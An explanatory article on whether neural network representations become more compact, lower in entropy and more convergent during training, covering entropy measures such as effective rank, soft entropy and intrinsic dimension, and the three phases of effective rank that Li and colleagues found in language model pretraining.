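# Whether neural representations become more ordered and lower in entropy during training

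## What the claim says

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers called representations, and computes its answer from them. At the start of training, the representations are close to arbitrary because the network's settings are random. According to a family of hypotheses in machine learning, training then makes them orderly, meaning compact, low in entropy, and very similar from one network to another. These hypotheses concern different quantities, and a network can satisfy one without satisfying another, but people often state them together as if they were a single hypothesis.

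### Training a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities in stages called layers, which run one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and produces a new list, called the token's hidden state or representation at that layer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), each number shows how strongly one artificial neuron is active. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two inputs have similar representations if their arrows point in similar directions.

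In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) single out the last token's hidden state at the last layer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from it and because it draws on all the text so far.

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that fix what each layer computes, to lower a score called the loss. In an example from *How a model got its weights*, a good model gives a high probability to "sugar" after "I like my coffee with cream and". The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave "sugar" a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth. The training procedure, gradient descent, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the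 average loss on one batch of text, then repeats this with the next batch.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. OLMo-2 7B, one of the openly published models that Li and colleagues examined, was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The blog post *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it* (2026) describes training a small model for two days and keeping 57 checkpoints. A statement that representations change "during training" is usually a comparison between checkpoints.

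Post-training covers the later stages of training that shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers and receives a reward when they pass a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

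### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and falls as probability concentrates on a few of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

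The formula works for any set of shares that add up to one, so "the entropy of a representation" is ambiguous. The shares might be the fractions of the variance (the amount by which hidden states differ from one another) along each direction of the space, the probabilities of the different hidden states that the network can produce, or the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. In the last case, the entropy describes the output. Each of these entropies can change without the others, so a reported fall in "entropy" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was measured.

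### Four readings of one claim

The broad claim is that training moves representations toward coherent, low-entropy structure. The LessWrong post *have you tried thinking about it as crystals* compares training to a liquid crystallising. Each atom in a liquid has to be described separately, while a crystal can be described by a few lattice parameters and some notes on its defects. A commenter objected that real crystallisation often reduces entropy only modestly, and that liquid helium-3 can even be more ordered than the solid. The analogy is not evidence about networks, but it usefully distinguishes restructuring information, which the post says crystallising does, from destroying it.

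The claim must mean more than low entropy, because a network that gave every input the same list of numbers would have very low entropy but be useless. The representations must also be "coherent", a term that researchers have interpreted in at least four ways.

On the geometrical reading, representations come to occupy fewer directions during training. A hidden state may consist of thousands of numbers, but a few directions may account for nearly all the variance across many inputs. Spectral compression is a fall in the number of directions in use, which researchers estimate with a quantity called effective rank.

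Information compression means that the hidden state carries less information about the input. If two sentences that differ only in a comma produce the same hidden state, nobody can recover the comma from it. This can help or hurt, depending on whether the comma matters for what follows.

Other researchers claim that separately trained models converge, meaning that they come to represent the same inputs as related in similar ways. To test this, researchers check whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in another. They don't match the raw numbers, because one model's 400th number has no special connection with another's. As the essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* points out, "the same" may mean the same overall geometry, the same near neighbours or something looser, and much of the disagreement between papers is over which of these should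 count.

The remaining reading concerns whether a model computes a concept with one reusable part or with scattered, overlapping pieces. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call the hope that good representations develop on their own as data and computing power grow "representational optimism". They doubt this and worry that ordinary training produces networks whose outputs look good but which duplicate the same computation in many places and mix unrelated computations together.

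Two models' representations can converge without either kind of compression. Suppose eight animals differ in three ways: large or small, living on land or in water, and eating plants or meat. If all eight are equally likely, identifying one takes 3 bits. Model A places them at the corners of a cube, with one axis for each difference, and model B uses the same cube, rotated. Every distance between animals is the same in both models, so the representations match perfectly. Each model spreads its variance evenly over all three directions and keeps all 3 bits.

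Now suppose model C puts the animals on a single line, with large ones at one end and small ones at the other, while model D also uses a single line but sorts by land and water. Both are as compact as they could be, with one direction and 1 bit each, but they barely agree on which animals belong together. Each model groups any given animal with three others, and only one of those three is the same in both models, slightly fewer than random grouping would give on average. A model that spaced all eight animals evenly along one line would also use one direction but would keep all 3 bits, so spectral compression does not entail a loss of information.

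Internal organisation can vary while everything else stays fixed. Two networks might both produce model A's cube, but one might use a single part to compute size for every animal, while the other uses separate mechanisms for land animals and water animals. Their hidden states at the layer with the cube would be identical, but the difference would show in later learning. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network with separate modules for arithmetic in calculus and arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method in one subject, its arithmetic in the other does not improve.

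### Where the idea comes from

One source of the claim is an old view of learning as compression. Anyone who can predict data well can also describe it briefly, and the shortest description often follows the process that produced the data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) draw on this view in *You Are What You Eat* when they call it unsurprising that networks acquire structure. They describe large models as starting unorganised and becoming more organised during training, although they expect the result to look more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb than like clean code.

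*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), presents a strong form of the theory. It starts from the premise that real data, such as photographs, fill only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. Learning then means finding that part and transforming it into a compact, structured representation. An online chapter, *Deep Representations as Unrolled Optimization*, describes the general method as compression that minimises, step by step, the data's entropy or its coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store the data to a given accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues interpret the layers of modern networks as the steps of such a process. This interpretation concerns how an input changes as it passes through the layers, and does not by itself imply that representations are more compact later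 in training than earlier. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, by contrast, proposes that representations, weights and the gradients that update them come into alignment during training, and infers that networks naturally learn compact representations.

Compression theorists favour compact representations but disagree over how much information about the input those representations should keep. In the information bottleneck theory, a network keeps only what is relevant to the answer. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) treats that as too little for a system that has to model the world, and adds a requirement that the system be able to regenerate what it observed.

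The idea also comes partly from observation. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers began finding in the mid-2010s that separate networks often represented the same concepts in similar, though far from identical, ways, and a few studies found more similarity among stronger models. These findings led to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the view that models are approaching a shared representation of the world behind their data.

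The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related and equally ambitious view, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He defines an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. The standard example is a gas, where a few variables such as temperature summarise the motions of countless molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

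*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the convergence but does not treat it as proof about the world. It argues that learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar selection pressures in similar environments, as in convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies despite very different ancestry because both had to move fast through water. But that shape also depended on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like either.

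Some of those pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so any learner benefits from compression. Describing an apple atom by atom takes something like 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, while describing it as an object takes only a handful, such as its position and momentum. Learners share their environment to different degrees. Everything in the universe is subject to the same physics, fewer learners share human scale or human senses, and systems trained on human writing also have that writing in common. The post therefore predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic and solid objects, but would have concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they had studied Earth.

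It also predicts that agreement between classifiers and people will be fragile. Image classifiers sort ordinary photographs much as people do, but a faint, deliberately chosen change to the image can make a classifier label an apple a "toaster" while a person still sees an apple. Classifiers built to give consistent answers across several image resolutions fail in ways that look more human. On the post's reading, human-like visual categories emerge from internet photographs, provided that the architecture includes such a constraint.

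One reader replied that the distinction between the two hypotheses is less clear than the post suggests. The reader argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, and that practically every learner is under both. If so, "similar pressures" is hardly a restriction. Both hypotheses predict agreement between two language models trained on much the same text, so such agreement cannot decide between them. The informative cases are those in which the data, the architecture or the training objective differ.

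### The claim about outputs

The four claims above concern the inside of a network. A fifth, often confused with them, is that training optimises a model toward particular outputs or, more strongly, that the finished model pursues those outputs. The weaker version is true almost by definition, because the loss scores outputs, but the next-token loss has no term for ordered hidden states. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* describes features, the concepts that a network represents, as reusable components that seemingly emerge from the computations during training without being targets themselves. On this account, any order among the hidden states is a by-product and needs a separate explanation.

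The claim is also confusing because the same words describe a model's outputs and its internal representations. In *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it*, "coherent" refers to the generated text, and a model can write coherent text whether or not its representations are ordered. "Low entropy" may likewise describe a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but this output entropy doesn't determine how many directions the hidden states use. The distinction matters in practice because, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.

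## How the entropy of a representation is measured

Researchers track a representation through training by running the same inputs through successive checkpoints, recording the hidden states at each one, and computing a single number from each set. Li and colleagues, for instance, used 15,000 passages of web text, each at most 512 tokens long, and recorded the last token's hidden state at the last layer. One family of measures is based on variance.

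### From hidden states to effective rank

As an example, four inputs might have the two-number hidden states (5, 7), (1, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 6). Their average is (3, 5). Subtracting it from each state, which is called centring, leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Centring removes whatever the inputs have in common, so only their differences count.

The next step is the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for every number in the hidden state. Its diagonal holds each number's variance, the average of its squared centred values, which is 2.5 for both numbers here. Off the diagonal is the average product of two different numbers, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Here it is 1.5. If F is the table of centred hidden states, with one row for each of M inputs, the covariance matrix is

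C = FᵀF / M

The eigenvalues of C are the variances along a new set of perpendicular axes, the principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. In the example the two numbers tend to rise together, so the main axis runs along the diagonal, with a variance of 4 along it and 1 across it. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives the share of the variance in each direction, pᵢ, which is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. Spectral entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares, usually with natural logarithms, and effective rank is its exponential:

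S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective rank = exp(S)

For the four inputs, S is 0.50 and the effective rank is 1.65. Without centring, the effective rank would be 1.14, because the shared offset of (3, 5) would make one direction dominate.

The exponential of the entropy S is the effective rank, which is roughly a count of the directions in which the hidden states vary. If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, S is ln 4, or 1.39, and the effective rank is exactly 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the large share contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.23, so S is 0.94 and the effective rank is 2.56. The ordinary rank of the matrix is still 4 because the hidden states vary in all four directions, but most of the variation is in one of them.

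Papers report this quantity in several forms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) divides S by its largest possible value, ln d for a hidden state of d numbers, so the result ranges from 0 to 1. Neuroscientists often use the participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², which gives large shares more weight. According to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024), the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, and the two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

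The name RankMe is a source of confusion. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, computed the shares from the singular values of the table of representations. For centred data these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues that Li and colleagues use under the same name. Square roots narrow the gap between large and small values, so the original version gives a higher number for the same data:

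| Shares of variance | Spectral entropy | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.58 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 2.23 |

All of these columns fall as the variance concentrates, but a figure from one column means little beside a figure from another.

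### Decay rate and intrinsic dimension

The eigenvalues of a language model's hidden states usually have a long tail. Li and colleagues describe it with a power law, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), and they call the exponent α-ReQ. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first at α = 1 and a hundredth at α = 2. Modest changes in the exponent can correspond to large changes in effective rank. With 1,000 directions, an exact power law gives an effective rank of about 180 at α = 1 and about 5 at α = 2.

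Unlike effective rank, the exponent does not depend on the hidden state's dimension, which helps when comparing models of different widths. But it is meaningful only if the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues object that they do not in collapsed representations, where many directions have almost no variance.

Effective rank counts straight directions, but the points may lie on a curve. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate any point on it, but an effective rank of 2, because its variance is spread evenly over two directions. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) gives the more extreme example of a spiral winding through ten dimensions. Describing the spiral takes many straight directions,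 but its intrinsic dimension is still 1, because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point.

A surface can also have an effective rank far above its intrinsic dimension. Suppose ten of the numbers in a hidden state are the cosine and sine of θ, 2θ, 3θ, 4θ and 5θ, where θ is an angle, and ten more are the same functions of a second angle. If the two angles vary uniformly and independently, all twenty numbers have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so their effective rank is exactly 20. Their intrinsic dimension is 2, because the two angles determine all of them. Training could therefore raise the effective rank by bending a surface into more directions, without adding degrees of freedom.

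Estimators of intrinsic dimension work with near neighbours because a smooth surface looks flat from close up. A popular one, TwoNN, uses the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for about half of all points. In ten dimensions this is true of only about one point in a thousand, because there is much more room for another neighbour at nearly the same distance. TwoNN estimates the dimension from these ratios. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) applied TwoNN to the layers of an image classifier, along with a linear measure, the number of principal directions that hold 90% of the variance. It found that dimension and curvature need not vary together.

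Dimension estimators that rely on small distances are sensitive to noise. Noise scatters points in every direction around the surface they lie near, and at small distances the estimator may measure only this scatter. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, tested TwoNN on noisy synthetic data of known dimension and got estimates that were much too high. Estimates can also be too low. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can make a many-dimensional set measure as one-dimensional. If a later layer undoes the stretching, the measured dimension changes even though the number of degrees of freedom stays the same.

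### Treating the hidden state as a random outcome

Another family of measures applies Shannon's formula to the hidden states themselves. This requires probabilities, which are hard to estimate by counting because hidden states are lists of continuous numbers and two inputs hardly ever produce exactly the same list. The traditional remedy is binning, which divides the range of each number into intervals and counts the hidden states in each resulting cell.

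Binning works well for estimating the entropy of a single number, but it fails for representations made of thousands of numbers. Dividing each of D numbers into b intervals gives b^D cells, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells even with two intervals per number. If 15,000 hidden states all land in different cells, as they nearly always will, the estimated entropy is the logarithm of 15,000 whatever the network has learned. *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with 500 simulated points. As the true dimension of the data increased, the binned entropy stuck at log₂ 500, about 8.97 bits. Coarser bins lower the estimate, but it then depends on the choice of bins.

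Using 50 bins also takes 50 times the memory of the hidden states alone, according to *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026). Grouping the hidden states into clusters and treating each cluster as an outcome takes less memory, but for the largest model in the paper, it would mean running a clustering algorithm separately on 64 layers at each of 150 checkpoints.

Liao and colleagues compute diffusion spectral entropy without using cells. They define a random walk over the n hidden states in the batch, in which a step to a close neighbour is more likely than a step to a distant one. An n-by-n matrix holds the step probabilities. They raise this matrix to the power t to represent t steps, normalise its eigenvalues, and put them into the entropy formula. If the hidden states form k well-separated clusters, the walk stays inside the cluster where it began. After many steps,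 k equal eigenvalues remain and the others are close to zero, so the entropy approaches ln k, which is 0 for one cluster and about 2.30 for ten.

The matrix grows with the number of inputs, not the width of the layer, so this method can handle wide networks. However, it is an alternative to Shannon's entropy rather than an estimate of it. The result depends on the number of steps and on what counts as close. With many steps, it reflects the number of clusters but very little of their shape.

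The soft-entropy estimator keeps the idea of cells but replaces the grid with random reference points. It first appeared in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), and Conklin and colleagues adapted it to large language models. They rescale every hidden state to length 1, so that all the states lie on a sphere, and place 100 random points on the same sphere. For each hidden state, they compute the cosine of its angle to every point (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They divide the cosines by a constant called the temperature, then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total to give shares that add up to one. Averaging these shares over all hidden states gives one probability for each reference point, and the soft entropy is the entropy of those probabilities.

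With three reference points, a temperature of 0.25 and cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.4, the shares are about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.01. If every hidden state points the same way, the average shares are the same, and the entropy is 0.24 of its maximum, ln 3. If half of the hidden states have the cosines in reverse order, the average shares are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, and the entropy rises to 0.79 of the maximum. A hidden state near the border between two reference points contributes to both, so a tiny movement changes its shares only slightly, whereas with binning it can move the whole state into a different cell.

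The temperature has to be lower for wider models. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so nearly all the cosines are close to zero. At a fixed temperature, the softmax would assign almost equal shares to every reference point, and models would appear more evenly spread just because they are wider. Conklin and colleagues correct for this with a temperature of roughly 1/√(2d ln m), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of reference points. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 reference points, the temperature is about 0.005.

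*Information Structure in Mappings* tests the estimator on normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, where the exact entropy is known. With only 100 samples, its error was smaller than that of binning or clustering, but clustering was slightly more accurate overall, especially in the higher dimensions. The test is reassuring but limited, because hidden states probably form clumps, unlike a normal distribution, and large models have thousands of dimensions. When Conklin and colleagues repeated one of their analyses with 50 reference points, the exact values changed but the overall course of training looked the same.

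Because of the rescaling, soft entropy does not depend on length, so two hidden states that point the same way count as identical even if one is ten times longer. Conklin and colleagues defend this by citing work which suggests that length mostly reflects word frequency. The rescaling also means that soft entropy and effective rank can change differently when training adds the same large vector to every hidden state. The states then all point in nearly the same direction, so soft entropy falls. Effective rank stays the same because centring removes the added vector.

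### Samples, outliers and tokens

The number of inputs limits every one of these measures. After centring, 100 hidden states can vary in at most 99 directions, however many numbers each contains. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule:

1 / measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

P is the number of inputs and Q is the number of neurons in the sample. The 1/Q term matters mainly in neuroscience, where experimenters can record only some of a brain's cells, while in an artificial network every neuron is available. Without that term, a representation with a true dimension of 200 has a measured dimension of about 67 with 100 inputs and about 197 with 15,000.

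Using the same number of inputs at every checkpoint does not entirely remove the bias from sample size. If the true dimension doubles from 200 to 400, the estimate from 100 inputs rises only from 67 to 80. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation where the same input or neuron appears more than once, and remove it by averaging only over terms with distinct inputs and neurons. They tested this on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they kept only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, but it still ranked the layers correctly by dimension. Li and colleagues varied the number and length of their passages and found the same sequence of changes over pretraining, so sample size is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

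A few directions with enormous variance can also dominate the result. Suppose 1,000 directions each have a variance of 1, which gives an effective rank of 1,000. Adding one direction with a variance of 1,000 lowers the effective rank to about 63 and the participation ratio to 4, even though the original directions and any information in them are unchanged.

A direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Li and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, and it got 97.0% right. Accuracy was still 96.6% after they removed the ten directions with the most variance from its representations. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and keeping the top 50 raised it only to 30.8%. For this task, the model depended on the many directions with less variance and barely needed the ones that contribute most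 to a low effective rank.

The choice of tokens changes what the batch represents. Li and colleagues use only the last token, whereas Conklin and colleagues average over every token and every layer. A third option is to average the hidden states within each sentence. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared sentence averages with last tokens by checking whether a sentence lay closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. The averages did consistently better on one of the two datasets. They also often got worse in the middle layers before recovering, while the last-token results tended to stay flat or improve slowly. A trend in one kind of representation may therefore be missing from another, even in the same model.

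Some studies compute entropy within a single prompt, treating its tokens as the batch, while others compute it across a dataset, with one hidden state per text. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a model gives all the tokens in a prompt the same hidden state, but a different one for each prompt, entropy within prompts is as low as possible and entropy across the dataset may be high. If every prompt contains the same varied collection of hidden states, entropy within prompts is high, but entropy across the dataset is as low as possible when each text is represented by its average. Rizwan and colleagues found that entropy within prompts falls toward the middle layers and then rises again. Chun and colleagues compared the last tokens of different sentences in Llama 3 and found the reverse pattern, with dimension highest around the middle layers. The two groups used different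 models and texts, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the difference.

### Low entropy without order

A network that maps every input to one point is useless, but it gets the lowest possible score on binned entropy, diffusion spectral entropy and intrinsic dimension. It also gets the lowest soft entropy if that point lies in the direction that the reference points cover least evenly. Spectral entropy is strictly undefined for this network because there is no variance to divide into shares, but a network whose representations vary along a single line gets the minimum effective rank of 1. Li and colleagues observed something similar very early in pretraining, when effective rank collapsed and the models produced repetitive text with little connection to the prompt.

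These measures also don't depend on which input produced which hidden state. Randomly reassigning a well-trained model's hidden states among its inputs, so that a sentence about cooking might get the hidden state of a sentence about tax law, would not change the covariance matrix, the distances between neighbours or the shares of the reference points. Every entropy in this section would therefore stay the same, even though nearby hidden states would no longer correspond to related inputs. Order in any useful sense also depends on which input each hidden state represents, so entropy alone can't measure it.

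Researchers sometimes want the entropy to be high. Garrido and colleagues devised RankMe to detect failed training in image models that learn without labels. When these models fail, it is usually because their representations collapse into too few directions. Across 110 models, those with higher rank were generally more accurate than others trained by the same method. But in one case the best model did not have the highest rank, and the researchers concluded that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also advise against using RankMe to compare different training methods.

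Diffusion spectral entropy can rise because a network is becoming more orderly. An untrained digit classifier's hidden states form a single cluster, and training separates them into ten, one for each digit, which raises the entropy from near 0 towards ln 10. Liao and colleagues found that the entropy increased during training, even when they trained networks on random labels, so a rise does not show that a network has learned anything general. Networks that began with high entropy first lost some of it and then gained it back. Among the three groups of 200 image classifiers in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024), the more accurate networks tended to have higher diffusion spectral entropy.

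Language models provide a further counterexample. Rizwan and colleagues found low entropy within prompts in the middle layers, and the simple classifiers they trained to identify each token from its hidden state were least accurate there. Yet these layers do not seem to have discarded the exact wording in favour of the meaning, because they also did relatively badly on several tests of meaning, including classification and retrieval. A similar dip in performance appeared in a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so compression alone cannot explain it.

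## How effective rank changes over pretraining

Li and colleagues found that effective rank falls, rises and then falls again during pretraining, while the loss goes down almost steadily. Pretraining therefore does not simply make representations more compact. The same broad sequence appears in two families of language models, but the final fall is less reliable than the early changes.

### Three phases

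Li and colleagues studied two families of models whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. From OLMo-2, developed by the research institute AI2, they used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights (1B and 7B). From Pythia, they used models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same texts in the same order. Li and colleagues measured last-token states on passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

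Effective rank collapses in the first phase, warmup, as the hidden states concentrate along a few dominant directions. This phase coincides with the start of training, when developers gradually raise the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The repetitive text mentioned in the previous section came from an OLMo-2 7B checkpoint at step 1,000, during this phase.

Effective rank then grows two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase that follows, variance concentrates along the dominant directions again and effective rank falls. The names describe whether effective rank rises or falls, not a goal of the network, which is trained on the same next-token loss throughout.

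The decay exponent of the eigenvalues falls during the expansion and rises during the contraction. Li and colleagues also found these phases when they used other collections of text.

The loss can fall smoothly while effective rank changes because it depends only on the model's output probabilities, and different geometries can produce the same probabilities. Suppose hidden states have a variance of 1 in each of two directions, for an effective rank of 2. Doubling their component along one direction and halving the output layer's weights for that direction leaves every prediction unchanged, but the variances become 4 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.65.

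### What improves in each phase

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A simple language model can predict the next token by looking up the most recent n-gram in its training text and counting which tokens followed it. Li and colleagues compared Pythia with a more flexible version, the ∞-gram model, which uses the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data. If a prompt ends in "she asked what the capital of France is" and the longest match in the data is "the capital of France is", the prediction depends only on those five words.

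The comparison used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. About 89% of the matched endings were five tokens or shorter, so the ∞-gram model was in practice a model of short phrases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers. It rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of it, then levelled off or declined slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rose steeply at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short patterns during the expansion and learn to combine information from longer contexts during the contraction. They suggest that TriviaQA depends more on this second ability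 than SciQ does.

The timing fits that explanation, but also fits others. Trivia questions are often only a sentence long, so the gain may come from knowing more facts rather than using more context. A steep rise in accuracy can also hide gradual progress, because an answer counts as wrong until the model gets it fully right. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic. The log-probability of the correct answer reached half of its eventual rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%.

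Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy was negatively correlated with effective rank, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. But two quantities that drift over the same training run tend to correlate even if neither affects the other. Accuracy also improved while effective rank was rising, so the relationship does not hold in every phase. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

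Billa makes the stronger claim that, for hard tasks, effective rank always collapses before the model acquires the ability. This held for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication in networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights. However, the collapse came within roughly the first 1,000 steps on every task, and Billa classified tasks as easy or hard by how late the networks learned them. Almost any ability that takes thousands of steps to learn would come after the collapse, so this order is weak evidence that the collapse leads to the ability.

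Billa trained classifiers to read the correct answer from the hidden states, and they often succeeded at checkpoints where the network still failed. On multiplication, the largest network tested this way got 47% of answers right just before it passed 50%, while the classifier identified 77% of the answer tokens. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the network had to get the whole answer right and the classifier had to identify only one token at a time. Still, they suggest that a representation can contain useful information before the network makes full use of it.

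### A toy model with the same phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues built a model simple enough to analyse with algebra. Each input s belongs to a class, which represents the next token. A single matrix θ turns the input into a representation, f = θᵀs. Each class has a vector w with as many entries as f, and the class's score is the dot product of w and f. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is cross-entropy, as in a language model.

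The toy model shares two more properties with language models. Some classes have more examples than others, just as "the" is far more common than "zebra". The representation also has fewer dimensions than there are classes, which Li and colleagues call an information bottleneck. A hidden state in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 dimensions, while the model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

For an example of class c, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes these changes:

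Δf = η (w_c − Σ pⱼwⱼ)

Δwⱼ = η (yⱼ − pⱼ) f

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The representation moves toward the correct class's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the class vectors. The correct class's vector moves toward the representation, while the other class vectors move away from it.

Frequent classes separate first because they supply more of these updates. Suppose there are four classes and the model initially gives each a probability of one quarter. Each example then pushes its class's vector by three quarters of ηf. In each pass through the data, a class with eight examples gets eight such pushes, while a class with one example gets one.

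Language models also seem to learn from frequency first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tested how well simple statistics, including word frequency, could predict the probabilities that models give to words. It reports that these statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation at an early peak, when word frequency had its strongest effect. The fit then dropped sharply as that effect weakened.

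*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. In Pythia and SmolLM2, another open model family, the embeddings of common tokens moved less between later checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, which learns by filling in hidden words and whose developers balanced its training data across languages. These results support the idea that frequency shapes the course of learning, but embeddings are not the hidden states whose rank Li and colleagues measured.

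Strong directions grow faster because the two updates feed each other. Representations change along the class vectors, and class vectors change along the representations. In a direction where both are already large, each gives the other a large push. In a direction where both are close to zero, neither moves much. If the two start out suitably balanced, Li and colleagues prove that they share the same principal directions, with the same size σᵢ in each, and that the size grows as

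dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

where gᵢ depends on the learning rate and on how well direction i lines up with the model's remaining errors.

Growth in proportion to size isn't enough to lower effective rank. Variance is proportional to the square of size, so two directions with sizes 2 and 1 again have an effective rank of 1.65. If both sizes grow by 10%, the shares and the effective rank stay the same. If the larger grows by 20% and the smaller by 10%, the effective rank falls to 1.59. The contraction therefore also requires the stronger direction to have the larger g, and the evidence for that comes from simulation rather than from the theorem.

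In the simulation, the frequent classes move apart first, and the representations line up with the class vectors. The representations then spread out, predictions for the frequent classes become more confident, and effective rank rises. The rare classes separate last and share existing directions because no unused ones are left. After about 200 steps, the strongest direction grows faster than the second strongest, and effective rank falls.

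Li and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When every class had the same number of examples, effective rank kept rising after the warmup and never contracted. The same happened with three dimensions for four classes, which is enough to place four points at equal distances from one another. When the loss was squared error instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and soon levelled off. With both squared error and unequal class sizes, the model learned only the most frequent classes.

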